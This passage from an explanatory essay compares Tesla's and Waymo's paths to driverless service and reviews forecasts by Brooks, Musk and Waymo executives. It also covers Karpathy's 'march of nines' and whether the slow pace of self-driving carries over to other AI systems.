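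Nobody knows what fraction of FSD's critical disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver hadn't taken over. Roth calculates that FSD has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash, but that ratio comes from cars whose drivers prevented many crashes. Tesla could estimate the fraction by replaying each takeover in simulation and checking what the software would have done next.

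A supervised drive through a new city is evidence that the system can handle the city's roads most of the time, and drives in 500 cities are evidence of very broad competence. Reliability depends on how long a system can go without a serious failure, and an attentive driver keeps most failures out of the crash record. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are strong evidence of reliability in five metropolitan areas, but the company has no comparable record on a mountain road in Montana.

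### Does broad training remove limits faster?

Tesla argues that learning to drive on many kinds of roads is the harder problem and that reliability will follow from data. Musk has called Waymo's approach "very localized" and fragile. If one network learns to drive on every kind of road, each improvement should help everywhere, and Tesla could extend driverless operation to millions of existing cars through a software update. Waymo, by contrast, has to build and equip each robotaxi and prepare each city.

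Roth quantifies this argument. FSD's distance between critical disengagements has doubled about once a year, and Roth puts Waymo's at roughly 48,000 miles when Waymo removed its safety drivers. If the trend continues, FSD would reach that distance around 2031. The projection is based on six data points, and its 90% interval spans about two orders of magnitude by 2032. Roth also writes that FSD improves everywhere at once and cites a state-by-state chart, but the chart assumes this by applying the national rate of improvement to every state.

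Musk has a poor forecasting record. In July 2025, he predicted that the robotaxi would serve half the US population by the end of the year. In January 2026, he said that about 10 billion miles of FSD data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, up from an earlier estimate of 6 billion. The fleet passed 10 billion miles in May, but Tesla still sells the system to owners as supervised.

The growth of Tesla's robotaxi service is better evidence in the company's favor. The service went from one unsupervised car at a time in March to more than half a million driverless miles a week in October, using cameras and no lidar. That growth would have been very difficult if broad training had not given the network most of the skills it needed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that it also refutes experts who thought safe driving required lidar, radar and detailed maps. It is too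 early to conclude that, because a few million miles are not enough to establish a low rate of serious crashes.

Critics reply that Tesla removed the monitors only after narrowing the domain and preparing the streets, much as Waymo does. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla could not repeat such labor-intensive work widely. If they are right, broad training gives a company a head start in each city, but local work still limits how fast it can expand. Tesla could answer them by publishing how many hours of local filming and labeling each new zone required. If Tesla's theory is correct, the number for Miami should already be close to zero.

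## What experts have concluded about machine learning from the pace of expansion

Researchers and executives often cite self-driving cars as evidence of how quickly AI can get from an impressive demonstration to reliable work. Their judgments are weaker evidence than crash rates or freeway closures, because most of these experts rely on the same public record, and those with inside knowledge usually have a company to promote. But some made forecasts with dates, which we can check.

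### Forecasts and their record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reviews 20 forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. By his count, none of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true.

The table compares some of his forecasts, and some by company leaders, with the situation in early December 2026.

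| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | 2018 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026 |
| Brooks: the same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | 2018 | Open; Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| Brooks: pickup and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city, no earlier than 2032 | 2018 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
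| Musk: Tesla robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025 | 2025 | No driverless service in any of them by then; Dallas and Houston opened in April 2026 |
| Brooks: Tesla is not on a path to a real robotaxi service | January 2026 | 558,000 driverless miles in one week of October 2026 |
| Mawakana: more than a million paid Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | Just over 500,000 in November |

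Brooks has a much better record than the executives, partly because of how he worded his forecasts. A forecast of "no earlier than 2025" is wrong only if the event happens before 2025, so delays can't disprove it as they can a forecast of "by 2020". Because self-driving projects ran late for a decade, most "no earlier than" forecasts were bound to be right.

Brooks's clearest miss is his forecast about pickups. He puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" because people help Waymo's cars remotely. That grade is too generous, since SAE's own examples of level 4 driving include a remote human advising a stuck car. The word "anywhere" in the forecast gives him a better defense, because the app chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

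Waymo and Tesla both moved faster than he forecast in January 2026. He thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had 14 by early September. He also considered Tesla's Cybercab years away from realistic deployment, but it entered service in September. The forecast for 50 cities still looks safe. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists about a dozen more cities in preparation, which would bring the total to 27 if they all opened in 2027.

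### Brooks on geography and human help

Brooks argues more broadly that the industry redefined success. A self-driving car used to mean one that took its owner anywhere without help, and it now means a taxi that works in a limited area with outside human support. He includes in that support remote assistants, workers who clean and charge the cars, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He concludes that the industry has not delivered the technology it promised, and that how often people intervene will determine whether the business is profitable.

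The geographic half of Brooks's argument has weakened since he made it, because Waymo went from five cities to fifteen in less than nine months. The argument still applies to winter weather. Brooks pointed out that Waymo had not said when it would serve cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, but it has no published record of driverless rides in snow.

When people help a robotaxi by advising it what to do next, that shows something about its driving ability, whereas closing a door for it only costs money. Brooks writes that remote staff are believed to intervene every few miles. If the fleet had requested help every three miles in early 2026, the 70 assistants on duty would have had about half a minute per request, with no breaks. That rate is therefore possible only if most requests take very little of their time.

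An incident outside Brooks's house in November 2025 is better evidence for his view. An empty Waymo car came down his steep street toward a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up, but it kept trying to pass, and he had to turn it away three times. It eventually turned around, and he infers that it had remote guidance. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and found another way. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the car apparently failed to recognize what people were doing, which was also part of the problem at freeway closures.

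### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo test car around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the long wait since then as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99% of the time has two, and he said each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

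If *c* is the work that one nine costs and *f*₀ is the failure rate at the start, the failure rate after an amount of work *W* is

*f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*W*/*c*)

A car that completes 90% of its ten-mile trips fails about once every 100 miles, which is good enough for a demonstration. At six nines (99.9999%), it would fail about once every 10 million miles. If each nine takes the same amount of work, the demonstration is only a sixth of the total. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's co-chief executive similarly says that getting started is fairly easy and that the hard problems are in the last 0.0001%.

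Karpathy estimated from memory that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. Roth's data on FSD suggest slower progress. If the distance between critical disengagements doubles every year, each nine, a tenfold improvement, takes 3.3 years.

Constant effort per nine is a more hopeful prospect than Koopman's heavy-tail argument, which implies that each nine would need many more test miles than the last if engineers fixed one kind of failure at a time. For the effort to stay constant, something has to offset the need for those extra miles, such as simulation or fixes that each remove many kinds of failure. Dolgov said in 2024 that Waymo had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, compared with 15 million driverless miles on real roads, and could turn one real event into thousands of variations.

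A company can also gain a nine of reliability by shrinking the domain. If the excluded roads and conditions would have caused nine-tenths of the failures per mile, leaving them out cuts the failure rate tenfold with no change in the software. Tesla began driverless rides in Austin in January 2026, but in June testers across the country were still reporting a critical disengagement every 1,950 miles. The date of a driverless launch therefore doesn't show how many nines the software has on ordinary roads.

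Karpathy also argues that self-driving is nowhere near done, because there are so few self-driving cars and because people still help them from hidden control centers. He admits that he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system, and Waymo's staffing figures rule out continuous remote driving. He is right that there are few cars. Herger puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, which is less than 0.01% of American cars, or about 26,000 by Brooks's figures.

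### Slow learning and slow proof

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance again. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours, while cars took over two decades because, they argue, safety limited how far developers could expand the driving at each step.

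Some faults appear only in real use. The Second Thoughts essay *Lab vs. Life* mentions idle Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

A company may expand slowly because its system learns slowly or because it needs a long time to show that the system is safe, and outsiders could easily mistake the second reason for the first. Suppose a company's cars never crash. It starts with 100 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, and doubles the fleet every year. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it would need about nine months to show that its injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and more than five years to show the same for deaths. If its software were only slightly better than human drivers, it would need much longer.

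Companies may also have to do better than the average driver. Dolgov says people hold a new technology to a higher standard, and that Waymo compares its software with a model of a very good driver who is never distracted. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* criticizes the public for holding machines to that higher standard.

Google's project began in 2009, but Waymo's first public safety data, in 2020, covered only 65,000 driverless miles. The software was probably not ready for most of those eleven years, so the need for proof can't explain the early delay. Part of the wait was for better methods. Dolgov says the AI of 2007 or 2009 had "nothing in common" with today's, and credits two advances from general AI research. Convolutional networks greatly improved image recognition around 2012. From about 2017, transformers, the kind of network behind language models,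 helped the software predict what other road users would do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison doesn't account for the fact that a company starting today has both methods from the beginning. Two decades is therefore probably an overestimate of how long the loop itself takes.

Some experts also argue that safety helps robotaxi companies succeed. Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. These experts attribute much of this difference to safety. Cruise's loss of its California permits supports their view, but the comparison covers only four companies, and Waymo's lead may also reflect its earlier start.

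### A long preparation, then rapid copying

Waymo's leaders draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. Mawakana called early 2026 "an inflection point" in an interview relayed by Claims Journal (2026). She said Waymo could sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but would need much longer in places without rules for robotaxis. In a talk later that year, Dolgov said exponential growth was finally under way. Half of Waymo's 20 million driverless rides had taken place in the previous seven months, according to PodRocket's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov*.

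This account fits the number of cities but not the number of rides. Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* gives a figure of nearly 500,000 rides a week for March 2026. If rides had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 1.1 million a week by November, roughly twice the actual figure. The plateau is weak evidence about driving ability, because rides also depend on how many cars Waymo has and how often storms stop them. It does show that a service can expand to new cities without growing exponentially.

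Waymo's executives also say that no company can skip the preparation. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said that Waymo had tried "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into steering commands. On their own, he said, these systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards he recommends favor a company with a long head start. Dolgov believes that cars requiring human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis.

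Tesla's driverless service is a partial counterexample, because it grew out of a supervised system. But Tesla first narrowed the domain and prepared the streets, so the supervised system hardly evolved into a driverless one naturally. Starting with a supervised system didn't save time either, since Karpathy joined the company's self-driving effort nine years ago.

### From driving to other AI systems

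Karpathy thinks the march of nines applies wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A bug in widely used software can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and programming involves far more kinds of task than driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay even for AI agents that book travel or handle customer service, because errors there are serious enough to make it difficult to learn from real-world experience.

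"AI as Normal Technology" also cites a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the problem. The failure had little to do with rare events, so it supports the paper's case for slow, careful deployment more than its argument about the long tail of rare situations.

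Patel objected that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer general-purpose models already have. Deploying such a model in a new field might then be like taking a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the newer models already provide so much. Waymo's expansion includes examples that fit each view. Waymo opened its Tampa service to everyone 11 months after announcing it, but public freeway rides began five years after suburban ones and have since stopped. Patel's comparison works only for fields that differ from earlier ones about as much as Tampa differs from Phoenix.

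Each additional robotaxi requires another car, whereas another copy of a language model costs very little to run. Karpathy accepted this point and said that anything made of bits is a million times easier than anything physical.

The biggest difference is what happens after an error. Thirumalai points out that physical AI has no "refresh" button. A car can't retry a left turn after a collision, but a system can retry many office tasks. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks, and a checker catches every failure and runs the task again. If the failures are independent, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9% without improving the model.

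This works only if the checker is reliable and the failures are independent. Three copies of one model may misread an instruction in the same way, much as three Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure on November 5. Some errors outside driving, such as a missed case of sepsis, are also irreversible.

Programming often meets these conditions, because automated tests and human reviewers can catch many mistakes before release. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real-world software engineering was modest. By January 2026, Brooks, who is skeptical of much else in AI, reported real progress in coding assistants. By September, Anthropic's Claude was writing over 90% of the company's new code, with engineers directing and reviewing the work, according to Infobae (2026). Evidently, a long tail of errors did not prevent heavy use where people could catch the errors.

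*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that they understate AI's overall impact. Second Thoughts adds two arguments that believers in fast progress might make. An AI that becomes extremely good at programming may acquire general skills that need little feedback from other fields, and companies that adopt AI early may outcompete cautious ones. Driving is a poor test of the second argument, because in states like California a company needs a permit to remove the driver. Where no such permit is required, a company can release a fallible system and correct it later, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and liability to discourage this in high-stakes work.
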